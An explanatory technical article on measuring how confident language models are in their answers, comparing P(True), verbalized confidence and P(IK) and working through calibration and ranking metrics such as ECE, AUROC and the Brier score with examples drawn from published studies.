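# P(True) and P(Correct): two ways to ask a language model how sure it is of an answer, and what each costs

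## What a confidence score is and how it is tested

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a language model's answer is correct. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the prose tells a user little about whether an answer is correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes these wrong answers partly to grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can gain points but never lose them, and developers who tune models to such tests end up with models that guess. A confidence score would let a user identify which answers are guesses.

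P(True) is one of two common ways to get such a score by asking the model itself. It is the probability that the model replies "True" when it is shown a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced it. For example, suppose the question is who the first president of the United States was, and the proposed answer is "George Washington". If the model gives the reply "True" a probability of 0.97, then P(True) is 0.97.

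P(Correct), which most papers call verbalized confidence, is the number a model writes when one prompt asks for both an answer and the probability that the answer is correct. If the prompt asks the same question and requests a percentage, and the model writes "George Washington, 95%", then P(Correct) is 0.95.

(Both figures are invented.) People confuse these two numbers with a third, the probability of the answer's own words. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) compares all three for the sum 952 − 55 and the answer 897: a stated confidence of 61%, the probability of the word "True" after the answer, and the probability of the string "897". The last is a different kind of measure because of how a model produces an answer.

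### From token probabilities to answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability, called the token probability, for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Interfaces that return token probabilities usually give their natural logarithms, called log-probabilities, so −0.105 means a probability of about 0.9.

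Temperature is a setting that controls how much the token choices vary. The software raises each token probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. Their probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at 2. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

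At any temperature above zero, the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as the real date is in autumn. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either 2 or 3, though the word has only one.

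### The probability of a wording and the probability of truth

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Suppose a model starts its reply to the president question with "Washington" 50% of the time and "George" 46% of the time, and follows "George" with "Washington" 98% of the time. "George Washington" then has a probability of 0.46 × 0.98, or about 0.45. Neither wording has a probability above one half, even though the model names Washington as the first president about 95% of the time.

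In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect for the way strings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for a fixed amount of probability. The split also shifts with the prompt. In an example from *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026), "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing about a patient. One prompt gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and a rewording with the same information gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for the shared meaning is 0.60 both times.

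The obvious fix is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) describes the probability of a correct response this way, as the probability of producing any one of a large set of equivalent correct responses. This is easy for "Washington", but Lin and colleagues point out that the possible paraphrases of a complicated claim are too many and too hard to delimit. Averaging over the tokens of a single answer doesn't avoid the problem either. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) explains that uncertainty between two acceptable phrasings raises the average just as uncertainty about the answer would.

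Even a perfect sum would give the probability that the model *gives* the answer, not the probability that the answer is true. A model that has picked up a misconception from its training text can repeat it every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests this gap on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. The experimenters drew five replies to each question, grouped them by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups, which is zero when all five replies mean the same. The entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, so the model was nearly as consistent when wrong as when right, and the measure separated the two only a little better than chance. TruthfulQA was built to collect confident errors, so agreement between samples may well be more informative on ordinary questions.

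P(True) and P(Correct) both come from asking the model directly whether an answer is correct. "Washington" and "George Washington" are both correct answers to the same question, so a good score should be high for both, however the model divides its probability between the two strings. Both scores still depend on what the model believes, so a misconception that produces a wrong answer can also produce the verdict "True" or the figure "95%". We therefore have to test whether the scores predict correctness, using questions whose answers are known.

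### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers rated 80% are correct. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting. At a minimum, the average forecast chance of rain should match the share of days when it rains. A stricter test is whether it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage.

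The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one groups answers with similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between each group's mean confidence and its share of right answers, and averages these differences, weighting each group by its size.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
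|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.8 | right | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.6 | right | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.3 | wrong | 0.09 |

With ten groups of equal width, the two answers at 0.9 share a group. One of them is right, so the gap is 0.4. The other three answers are each in their own group, with gaps of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and the ECE is 0.34. With only two groups, split at 0.5, the same five answers have an ECE of 0.10, because the wrong answer at 0.9 is now in a group whose average confidence is close to its accuracy.

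Using only five answers exaggerates the effect, but it doesn't go away with more data. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, use ten groups of equal width and warn that the result is sensitive to this choice. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of answers in each. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, describe squaring the gaps before averaging them, which would turn the 0.34 above into 0.12. So the "ECE" reported in one paper can be a rather different quantity from the "ECE" in another.

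However the answers are grouped, the ECE is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, as long as the gaps are not squared. In the example, average confidence is 0.7 and accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is at least 0.1. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, answered 48% of the single-answer questions correctly with an average P(True) of about 79%. The model was therefore overconfident on those questions, with an ECE of at least about 0.31.

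### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model can get an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same score, equal to its average accuracy. In the example, it would give all five answers a score of 0.6, and three of the five are right, so confidence matches accuracy exactly. But the score is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Tian and colleagues make the same point with a random guesser on two-way questions, which gets a perfect ECE by always reporting 50%.

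AUROC measures what the constant score lacks. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting one half. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", after a curve that gives the same number.) The five answers contain three right and two wrong, which makes six pairs:

- The right answer at 0.9 ties with the wrong one at 0.9 and beats the wrong one at 0.3, for 1.5 points.
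- The right answer at 0.8 loses to the first and beats the second, for 1 point.
- The right answer at 0.6 does the same, for 1 point.

That is 3.5 points out of 6, an AUROC of 0.583. The constant score ties in all six pairs, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. If the wrong answer scored at 0.9 had been given 0.5 instead, every right answer would have outranked every wrong one, and the AUROC would have been 1.

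AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five confidences leaves it at 0.583, even though the scores are now far too low. A user with some labelled examples can often repair calibration afterwards, but no rescaling that keeps the scores in order will improve a poor AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues found that models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that recomputing the probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

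The "AUC" in Tian and colleagues' tables is a different measure from AUROC, so GPT-4's 0.95 on trivia questions in that paper is not an AUROC of 0.95. Their measure averages the accuracy of the answers that remain as one discards more and more of the least confident ones. It therefore rises with the model's accuracy even when the scores carry no information, and the constant score above would get about 0.6 on it.

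### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The last column of the table adds up to 1.11, and dividing by the five answers gives a Brier score of 0.222. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from the one answer that was wrong at 0.9. The Brier score doesn't require grouping the answers, and it reflects both calibration and discrimination. Halving the five confidences worsens it from 0.222 to 0.276. The constant score gets 0.24, slightly worse than the original five, despite its perfect calibration.

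Let q be the true chance that an answer is right and p the stated confidence. The expected squared difference between p and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, and the second doesn't depend on p. The expected score is therefore lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance, which is why people trust this measure. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. If q is 0.8, a stated confidence of 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, and a stated confidence of 1.0 gives 0.20.

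The second term remains even when the confidence is exactly right, and it depends on how hard the questions are for the model. A calibrated model therefore doesn't get a Brier score of zero, and the score means little without a baseline. Guessing among four options and reporting 25% each time gives an average score of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use that as their baseline for stated confidence on multiple-choice questions. Five of their fifteen models did worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, at 0.367.

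All of these tests take a list of scores and outcomes, and the arithmetic is the same wherever the scores came from. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), for instance, applies both ECE and the Brier score to P(True) and to a stated percentage from OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

### What users do with a score, and what they can read

A user can withhold a doubtful answer, have somebody check it, or pass the question on to a stronger model. In each case, the user sets a threshold and treats answers that score below it as doubtful. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 keeps four answers, three of them right, which raises accuracy from 60% to 75%. A threshold of 0.85 keeps only two answers and lowers accuracy to 50%, because one of the two is the confident error, which no threshold up to 0.9 removes.

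Which test matters depends on how a firm sets its threshold for checking answers. If it has the budget to check a fifth of them, it needs to find the fifth most likely to be wrong, and the order of the scores is enough for that. Suppose instead that an undetected error costs $100 and a check costs $5. A check is then worth its cost whenever the chance of error is above 5%, so the firm should check every answer with a confidence below 0.95. This rule treats the score as the actual probability that an answer is right, so it fails if answers rated 0.95 are right only 70% of the time.

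What a user can measure depends on their access to the model. An open model, such as Llama or Qwen, has weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) that anybody can download and run. Whoever runs one can read the probability of every possible next token, including "True" after a proposed answer.

A proprietary model is available only through its provider's interface, and the provider sets the price and decides what the interface returns. It always returns text but may not return token probabilities. Microsoft's reference for OpenAI models describes a setting that returns the log-probability of each output token, while the interface described in Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* ignores the same request. P(Correct) needs only text, so it works whether or not token probabilities are available. Without them, a user can still estimate P(True) by asking for the verdict many times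 and counting how often the model answers "True", as Tian and colleagues did with ChatGPT.

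## P(True) read from the probability of the word "True"

Reading P(True) takes two prompts. One holds only the question, and the model's reply to it becomes the proposed answer. The other holds the question together with that answer and asks whether the answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues set out this verification prompt as a quiz with two options. With a question about Australia in place of their own examples, it looks like this:

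```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Sydney
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The prompt stops where the verdict belongs, so the natural next token is the label of one of the options. The software doesn't need the model to write one. It reads the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" as the next token and computes the share that belongs to "True":

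P(True) = p(True) / (p(True) + p(False))

Suppose the model gives "(A)" a probability of 0.27 and "(B)" a probability of 0.63, and spreads the remaining 0.10 over other tokens, such as a line break. P(True) is then 0.27 / 0.90, or 0.30. Dividing by the sum of the two probabilities (normalizing) excludes the 0.10, which has no bearing on whether Sydney is the capital. Without that step, a model that often opens its replies with a line break would give every answer a low P(True).

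The same number can be computed directly from the model's logits, the raw scores it gives every token before turning them into probabilities. A token's probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of e raised to each logit in the vocabulary. That sum is the same for "True" and "False", so it cancels, and P(True) equals 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". In the example, d is about −0.85, which again gives 0.30. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) computes P(True) this way.

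Kadavath and colleagues adopted the True/False format after another format failed. They had replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" to test whether a model could reject every concrete answer. Accuracy fell sharply, and even their largest model chose the new option too rarely. They then took existing multiple-choice questions and asked for a True/False verdict on the correct option and on one random wrong option. The largest model was well calibrated on this test, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. But people had written those options, and a model's own answers were harder for it to judge.

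### The 2022 experiments

The study used four Anthropic models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (learned numbers). They were raw text predictors with no training as chat assistants. Each model answered questions from five main tasks at a temperature of 1 and then judged its own answers:

- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
- Lambada, where the model fills in a missing word at the end of a passage
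- arithmetic problems
- GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, for which the model judged its full written solution
- HumanEval, a set of short programming problems

Kadavath and colleagues found that zero-shot P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Their prompt contained six worked examples, although "zero-shot" normally means there are none. Three had the verdict "True" and three had "False". One gave 37 as a correct answer to 33 + 4, and another gave James Monroe as an incorrect answer to the question of who the third US president was. They used the same six examples for every task and kept the first version they wrote, without tuning it.

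Even so, the 52-billion-parameter model's scores noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones. But almost all the arithmetic answers, including wrong ones, scored above 0.5, so a user who rejected only answers below 0.5 would have rejected hardly any.

Calibration improved when the prompt included 20 worked examples from the same task, each with a question, a proposed answer and the correct verdict. Adding examples improved AUROC much less. A plausible explanation is that the 20 verdicts show the model roughly how often answers to this kind of question are right, which moves all the scores closer to that rate without much changing their order. The experimenters drew the examples from the test questions, so anyone who wants the same benefit needs some similar questions with known answers.

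Keeping only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5 improved accuracy more for larger models. The largest model's answers above this threshold were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. On GSM8k and HumanEval, the fixed prompt seemed to select answers better than the 20 examples did. Kadavath and colleagues tentatively attributed this to the length of the answers.

The models' Brier scores need careful interpretation because they did not improve steadily with model size on the harder tasks. The smallest models got almost every programming problem wrong, so they could get a very low Brier score by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

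Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size, to test whether a model's own answers are especially hard for it to judge. Answers from smaller models were easier for judges of all sizes to classify, and larger judges did better throughout. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between right and wrong, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

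They also tried to detect when a model didn't know an answer by sampling 200 answers to each question and estimating their entropy. On HumanEval this worked worse as the models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs. P(True) avoids that problem because it is measured for one program at a time.

### Showing the model other candidate answers

Another version of the prompt listed five of the model's own sampled answers before asking it to judge one of them. For the question about the third president, the list contained Thomas Jefferson twice, and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The prompt introduced them as brainstormed ideas and then asked whether "James Monroe" was true. The list lets the model compare the proposed answer with alternatives, and repetitions roughly indicate which answer the model produces most often.

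This improved performance significantly on trivia, Lambada and arithmetic, but less on written solutions and programs. Combining the list with 20 worked examples gave the best Brier score on every task.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* tests a similar list of candidates on newer models. For Llama 3.1 70B on questions with a single correct answer, adding the list improved how well P(True) ranked correct answers above wrong ones, raising its AUROC from 0.729 to 0.760. It also made the model more overconfident, raising the average P(True), already far above the model's accuracy, from 79% to 88%.

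The gain also depended on reading token probabilities. When the experimenters instead estimated P(True) from repeated verdicts, the same list lowered AUROC from 0.681 to 0.626. One likely reason is that P(True) averaged near 88%, so many answers got "True" every time and tied, whereas token probabilities still distinguish 0.97 from 0.999.

The same experiment also tests P(True) on questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, such as "name one person who held this office between these years". Llama's accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on questions with six. The average share of sampled answers that agreed with each other fell from 51.3% to 35.9%, because the model alternated between correct answers. Average P(True), without the list, also fell when it should have risen, but only from 79.2% to 75.4%.

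On a mixture of all these questions, the AUROC of P(True) was 0.667 without the list and 0.711 with it.

### P(IK), a prediction made before the answer

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, computed before the model has given any answer. P(IK) depends only on the question, whereas P(True) also depends on the answer and should be very different for "Sydney" and "Canberra".

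Owain Evans, an AI researcher, suggested illustrating the difference between P(IK) and P(True) by asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks integers at random will be right about three quarters of the time, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75, even if it can't identify composite numbers. If it can, its P(True) should be near 1 for the answer 91 (7 × 13) and near 0 for 97, which is prime.

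P(IK) requires training, whereas P(True) requires only a prompt. The experimenters sampled 30 answers to each training question and marked each answer right or wrong. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict the label. They also considered having the model write its confidence as a percentage, in steps of ten, but dropped the idea after early experiments brought no major gains.

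The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for the largest model after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, arithmetic, Lambada and a set of Python functions.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 |

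GSM8k is the only task in the table that neither training set contained. Training on trivia carried over very well to arithmetic but poorly to Lambada, where the model gave uniformly low scores. Its Brier score on Lambada was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every answer a score of 0.5.

P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the training questions came with none. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised P(IK) to 78%.

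It's less clear that P(IK) measures what a particular model knows rather than how hard a question is for models in general. To separate the two, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and compared them on the trivia questions that only one got right. Model A's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averaged 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, but only by about six percentage points, so a good part of P(IK) may reflect general difficulty.

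### Reading the verdict from current models

A raw text predictor continues the prompt, so after "The proposed answer is:" it will usually produce a label. A chat assistant writes a reply, which may begin in other ways, so using the formula requires some care in choosing which tokens count as "True" and "False".

The simplest complication is that "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a leading space are separate tokens in many vocabularies, and a model can divide its probability among them. Suppose "True" has 0.40 without a space and 0.25 with one, "TRUE" has 0.05, and "False" has 0.20 without a space and 0.05 with one. Counting only "True" and "False" without a space gives 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. Counting all five tokens gives 0.70 / 0.95, or 0.74. Phalod adds up the common variants on each side before applying the formula, and ends the prompt with a space after "Answer:" to make the form of the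 next token more predictable.

A reply may also open with a bold marker or a phrase such as "The proposed answer is", in which case the first token is not a verdict. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) compares 34 ways of scoring the answers of models that take both images and text. One of them, called P(True) Search, looks for a "True" or "False" token in the reply and uses its probability. This handles formatting, but it can pick up a word that isn't the verdict, as in "This would be True if the question were about the largest city".

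A deeper problem is that many current models reason before replying, and the probability of "True" then depends on what the reasoning concluded. Suppose that 70% of the time the model's reasoning approves the answer, after which "True" has a probability of 0.99, and that 30% of the time it rejects the answer, after which "True" has a probability of 0.02. The overall probability of "True" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70. But each reply contains only one chain of reasoning, so the token probability is either 0.99 or 0.02, not 0.70. Smith and Ferrie report that such models caused difficulties for the version of P(True) that relies on token probabilities, which was not designed for them. Averaging the token probability over several replies would recover the 0.70, and counting how often the verdict is "True" gives much the same result without token probabilities.

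The normalized formula needs the probabilities of both words, but some interfaces return only the probability of the token that the model chose. CVS Health's *P(True)*, a documentation page for the software library UQLM, describes a score that needs only that probability. The score is the probability of "True" if the model replies "True", and one minus the probability of "False" if it replies "False".

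This rule assigns the probability of all other tokens to whichever word the model did not choose. In the Sydney example, the model would reply "False" with a probability of 0.63, so the score would be 0.37, compared with 0.30 from the normalized formula. In general, let n be the normalized P(True) and r the probability of all tokens other than the two words. The score is too low by n × r when the reply is "True" and too high by (1 − n) × r when it is "False". The error is never larger than r, so it is negligible if the model almost always replies with one of the two words.

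When r is large, however, the rule can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.46 and "False" 0.44 for the first answer, and these numbers are swapped for the second. The normalized formula gives the first answer 0.51 and the second 0.49, but the rule gives them 0.46 and 0.54. Only scores near the middle are at risk, but an interface that returns only one token also leaves out other spellings of the same verdict, and their probability adds to r.

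### P(True) against the likelihood of the answer

P(True) requires an extra prompt for every answer, while the probability of the answer's own words is available as soon as the model answers. Phalod tested whether the extra prompt is worthwhile, using five small open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions, and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

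For each option, the software computed the log-probability of the option's tokens and took the highest-scoring option as the model's answer, so the models did not write answers themselves. Phalod scored the options both by the average log-probability per token and by the sum over all tokens. In both cases, the software converted the scores into shares that add up to one across the options and used the winning option's share as the confidence. P(True) came from asking the same model whether the answer chosen by the average was correct. The table gives the AUROC of each measure.

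| Questions | Model | Average likelihood | Summed likelihood | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| | Qwen 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 |
| | Qwen 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| | TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| | Qwen 1.5B | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
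| | Qwen 7B | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| | TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On the science questions, P(True) was clearly the best measure for Phi-2 and both Qwen models. For Qwen 7B, it beat the average likelihood by 0.331 (95% confidence interval 0.293 to 0.369). On TruthfulQA, the summed likelihood beat P(True) for all five models. TinyLlama's score of 0.363 is well below 0.5, so its wrong answers tended to get a higher P(True) than its right ones. Misconceptions that affect both a model's answer and its verdict on that answer would explain the contrast, but the two sets of questions differ in many other ways, and Phalod doesn't claim to have shown the cause.

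The comparison with summed likelihood is not exact. Summed likelihood sometimes picks a different option from average likelihood, so its AUROC is calculated from a somewhat different set of right and wrong answers.

A more practical comparison is what share of questions a system could answer while keeping its error rate at 10% or less. On the science questions, Qwen 7B could answer 46.3% if it used P(True) to decide which to answer, 33.4% with the summed likelihood and 0.9% with the average. On TruthfulQA the figures were 0.3%, 11.8% and 0.4%. With the same model and prompt, P(True) was therefore the best of the three methods on the science questions and nearly useless on TruthfulQA.

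Good ranking did not guarantee good calibration either. Qwen 7B had the highest AUROC in the study on the science questions, but its P(True) had an expected calibration error of 0.239 there, compared with 0.155 for the summed likelihood. Phi-2 ranked its answers less well but had an error of only 0.064.

Phalod also tried a verification prompt with a different opening sentence that presented the task as an audit. On the science questions, this changed the AUROC of P(True) by at most 0.026. On TruthfulQA, it raised the AUROC for Qwen 1.5B from 0.548 to 0.620, which moved P(True) from below the average likelihood to slightly above it. Phalod tested only two wordings, so the AUROC could well vary more across others.

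The DeepSeek model's poor results deserve less weight than they seem to. It was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but the experiment read its verdict from the next token, before any reasoning. It also answered only 27.8% of the science questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options, so it was unlikely to be a good judge of the answers. The same applies to TinyLlama, which did about as badly on the questions.

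In *Large Language Models for Education*, Perez, Shimogawa and colleagues (2025) built a teaching assistant for a graduate chemistry course and also found differences between developers' models. On 40 biological chemistry questions, OpenAI's models were better than Meta's at assessing their own answers. The sample is small, and both companies have since released much stronger models.

All of Phalod's results come from multiple-choice questions and models with at most about 8 billion parameters. The experiment with Llama 3.1 70B tested a larger model that wrote its own short answers. On questions with a single correct answer, a score based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.729 for P(True) and 0.760 for the version with a list of candidates.

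## P(True) estimated by sampling answers and repeating the question

When an interface returns only text, a user can estimate P(True) as the share of "True" among repeated verdicts, because each verdict comes out "True" with a probability of P(True). A user can also sample several answers to the same question and collect verdicts on all of them, which gives a score for the question as a whole. The full procedure has three steps:

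1. Sample N answers to the question.
2. Send the verification prompt M times for each answer and record the verdicts.
3. Take the share of "True" for each answer, then average the N shares.

Let v_ij be 1 if verdict j on answer i is "True" and 0 if it is "False". Then

sampled P(True) of answer i: p_i = (v_i1 + … + v_iM) / M

question-level P(True): P = (p_1 + … + p_N) / N

Every call should start from a fresh prompt. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) analyses a very similar procedure, and its proofs rely on this condition because it makes the calls independent. If a user asked for ten verdicts in one conversation, the earlier verdicts would be in the prompt for the later ones, and the model could repeat them.

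Suppose a model answers the question about the capital of Australia ten times and then gives ten verdicts on each answer. The verdicts in this table are invented.

| Answer | Times sampled | "True" verdicts out of ten, each time | Share of "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 9, 10, 9, 10, 8, 9 | 55/60 = 0.92 |
| Sydney | 3 | 3, 4, 2 | 9/30 = 0.30 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 1 | 1/10 = 0.10 |

Of the 100 verdicts, 65 are "True", so the question-level P(True) is 0.65. The verification prompt was identical all six times the answer was "Canberra", so the number of "True" verdicts varied from 8 to 10 only by chance. If a system picks the answer with the highest share of "True" verdicts and reports that share as its confidence, the reported figure tends to be too high. Here it would report 1.00 for "Canberra", when the pooled figure is 0.92. Collecting new verdicts on the chosen answer removes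 this bias.

### What the question-level score estimates

The 0.65 estimates the chance that the model writes an answer and then judges it true. It averages over the sampled answers, so it isn't specific to any one of them. If a system shows its user "Canberra", the relevant score is the one for that answer, 0.92. The 0.65 is more useful when the system has to decide, before choosing an answer, whether to pass the question to a stronger model.

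Rautenberg and Schippkus give a formula that shows how this score relates to accuracy. Let a be the chance that a sampled answer is right, t the chance that a right answer gets the verdict "True", and f the chance that a wrong one does. The chance that a sampled answer gets the verdict "True" is then

a × t + (1 − a) × f

In the example, a is 0.6, t is 0.917 and f is 0.25 (10 of the 40 verdicts on wrong answers), so the formula again gives 0.65. If every verdict is correct, the formula reduces to a, the share of sampled answers that are right. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) to predict this share.

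The two kinds of wrong verdict can cancel out. A model that approved 75% of its right answers and 37.5% of its wrong ones would score 0.60 on this question, the same as a model with perfect verdicts. So a question-level score can be well calibrated even when the individual verdicts are poor.

### Similar names for different kinds of repetition

Papers use similar names for scores that repeat different things. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the name "PTrue Sampling" for a score taken from one token probability rather than repeated verdicts. The verification prompt includes ten sampled answers as context, like the five in Kadavath and colleagues' prompt. The paper uses "PTrue Empirical" for repeated verdicts on one answer. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, "Consis" refers to agreement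 between answers and "P_True-Consis" refers to repeated verdicts.

The table shows what ten repetitions involve in each case.

| What is repeated | Calls | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten verdicts on one answer | 1 + 10 = 11 | That answer |
| Ten answers listed in one prompt, with one token probability for one of them | 10 + 1 = 11 | That answer, compared with the others |
| Ten answers, with one token probability for each | 10 + 10 = 20 | The question, after averaging |
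| Ten answers, with ten verdicts on each | 10 + 100 = 110 | The question, after averaging |

### How precise repeated verdicts are

For one answer, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is √(p(1 − p)/M), where p is the answer's P(True) and M is the number of verdicts. If p is 0.8, the standard error is about 0.13 with 10 verdicts and 0.04 with 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many verdicts.

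The formula understates the uncertainty when all the verdicts agree. A share of 1.00 gives a standard error of zero, but an answer with a P(True) of 0.74 will still get ten "True" verdicts out of ten about 5% of the time.

Ten verdicts can also produce only eleven different scores, so many answers tie. If two answers have a P(True) of 0.97 and 0.90, token probabilities would always rank the first above the second. With ten verdicts on each, the first scores higher about 54% of the time, the two tie about 35%, and the second scores higher about 11%.

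*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) measures how much coarse scores reduce a model's success at picking the best of several replies. With the noise held constant, recovery, the paper's measure of success, fell from 57.6% with continuous scores to 51.1% with ten score levels and 40.8% with five.

The experiment with Llama 3.1 70B shows the same kind of loss for P(True). Sampling barely changed the average P(True), which stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the average from token probabilities in all eight comparisons (four kinds of question, each with and without a list of candidates). Noise and ties are therefore the likely explanation for the lower AUROC with sampling (0.681, against 0.729 with token probabilities, on questions with a single correct answer).

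Repeated verdicts don't always do worse than the token probability. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* tested both on replies that were supposed to stick to supplied documents. For a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, ten verdicts gave an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.63 for the token probability. Neither method was informative for the other two models.

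The two versions in that comparison differ in more than whether they sample replies or read the token probability. The token version uses the probability of "True" without dividing by the total for "True" and "False". The sampled version counts any reply that contains the word "True", which would include "That is not True".

The method also needs a rule for replies that contain neither "True" nor "False". In the earlier Sydney example, the share of "True" among all replies estimates 0.27, while its share after discarding the unusable replies estimates the normalized P(True) of 0.30.

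More verdicts reduce random error, but they can't correct a model's mistaken belief. Rautenberg and Schippkus prove that if a single verdict approves a wrong answer with probability f < ½, a majority of K verdicts approves it with probability at most e^(−2K(½ − f)²). For f = 0.25 and K = 17, the bound is about 12% and the exact probability is about 1%. Their experiments matched the theory, but the judge was synthetic and gave the wrong verdict at random 25% of the time, whatever the answer.

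A real model's f varies from one wrong answer to another. If a common misconception gets the verdict "True" 60% of the time, the majority of 17 verdicts will be "True" about 80% of the time, so voting makes the result worse.

### Another answer or another verdict

The question-level score has two sources of random error: which answers the model happens to give, and which verdicts they happen to get. Let A be the variance of P(True) between sampled answers, and V the average of p(1 − p) over those answers. The variance of the question-level score is

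A/N + V/(NM)

Sampling more answers shrinks both terms, while collecting more verdicts per answer shrinks only the second. If we treat the shares in the Canberra example as exact, A is 0.110 and V is 0.118. With ten answers and ten verdicts on each, the answers contribute 0.0110 to the variance and the verdicts 0.0012, so the standard error is 0.11.

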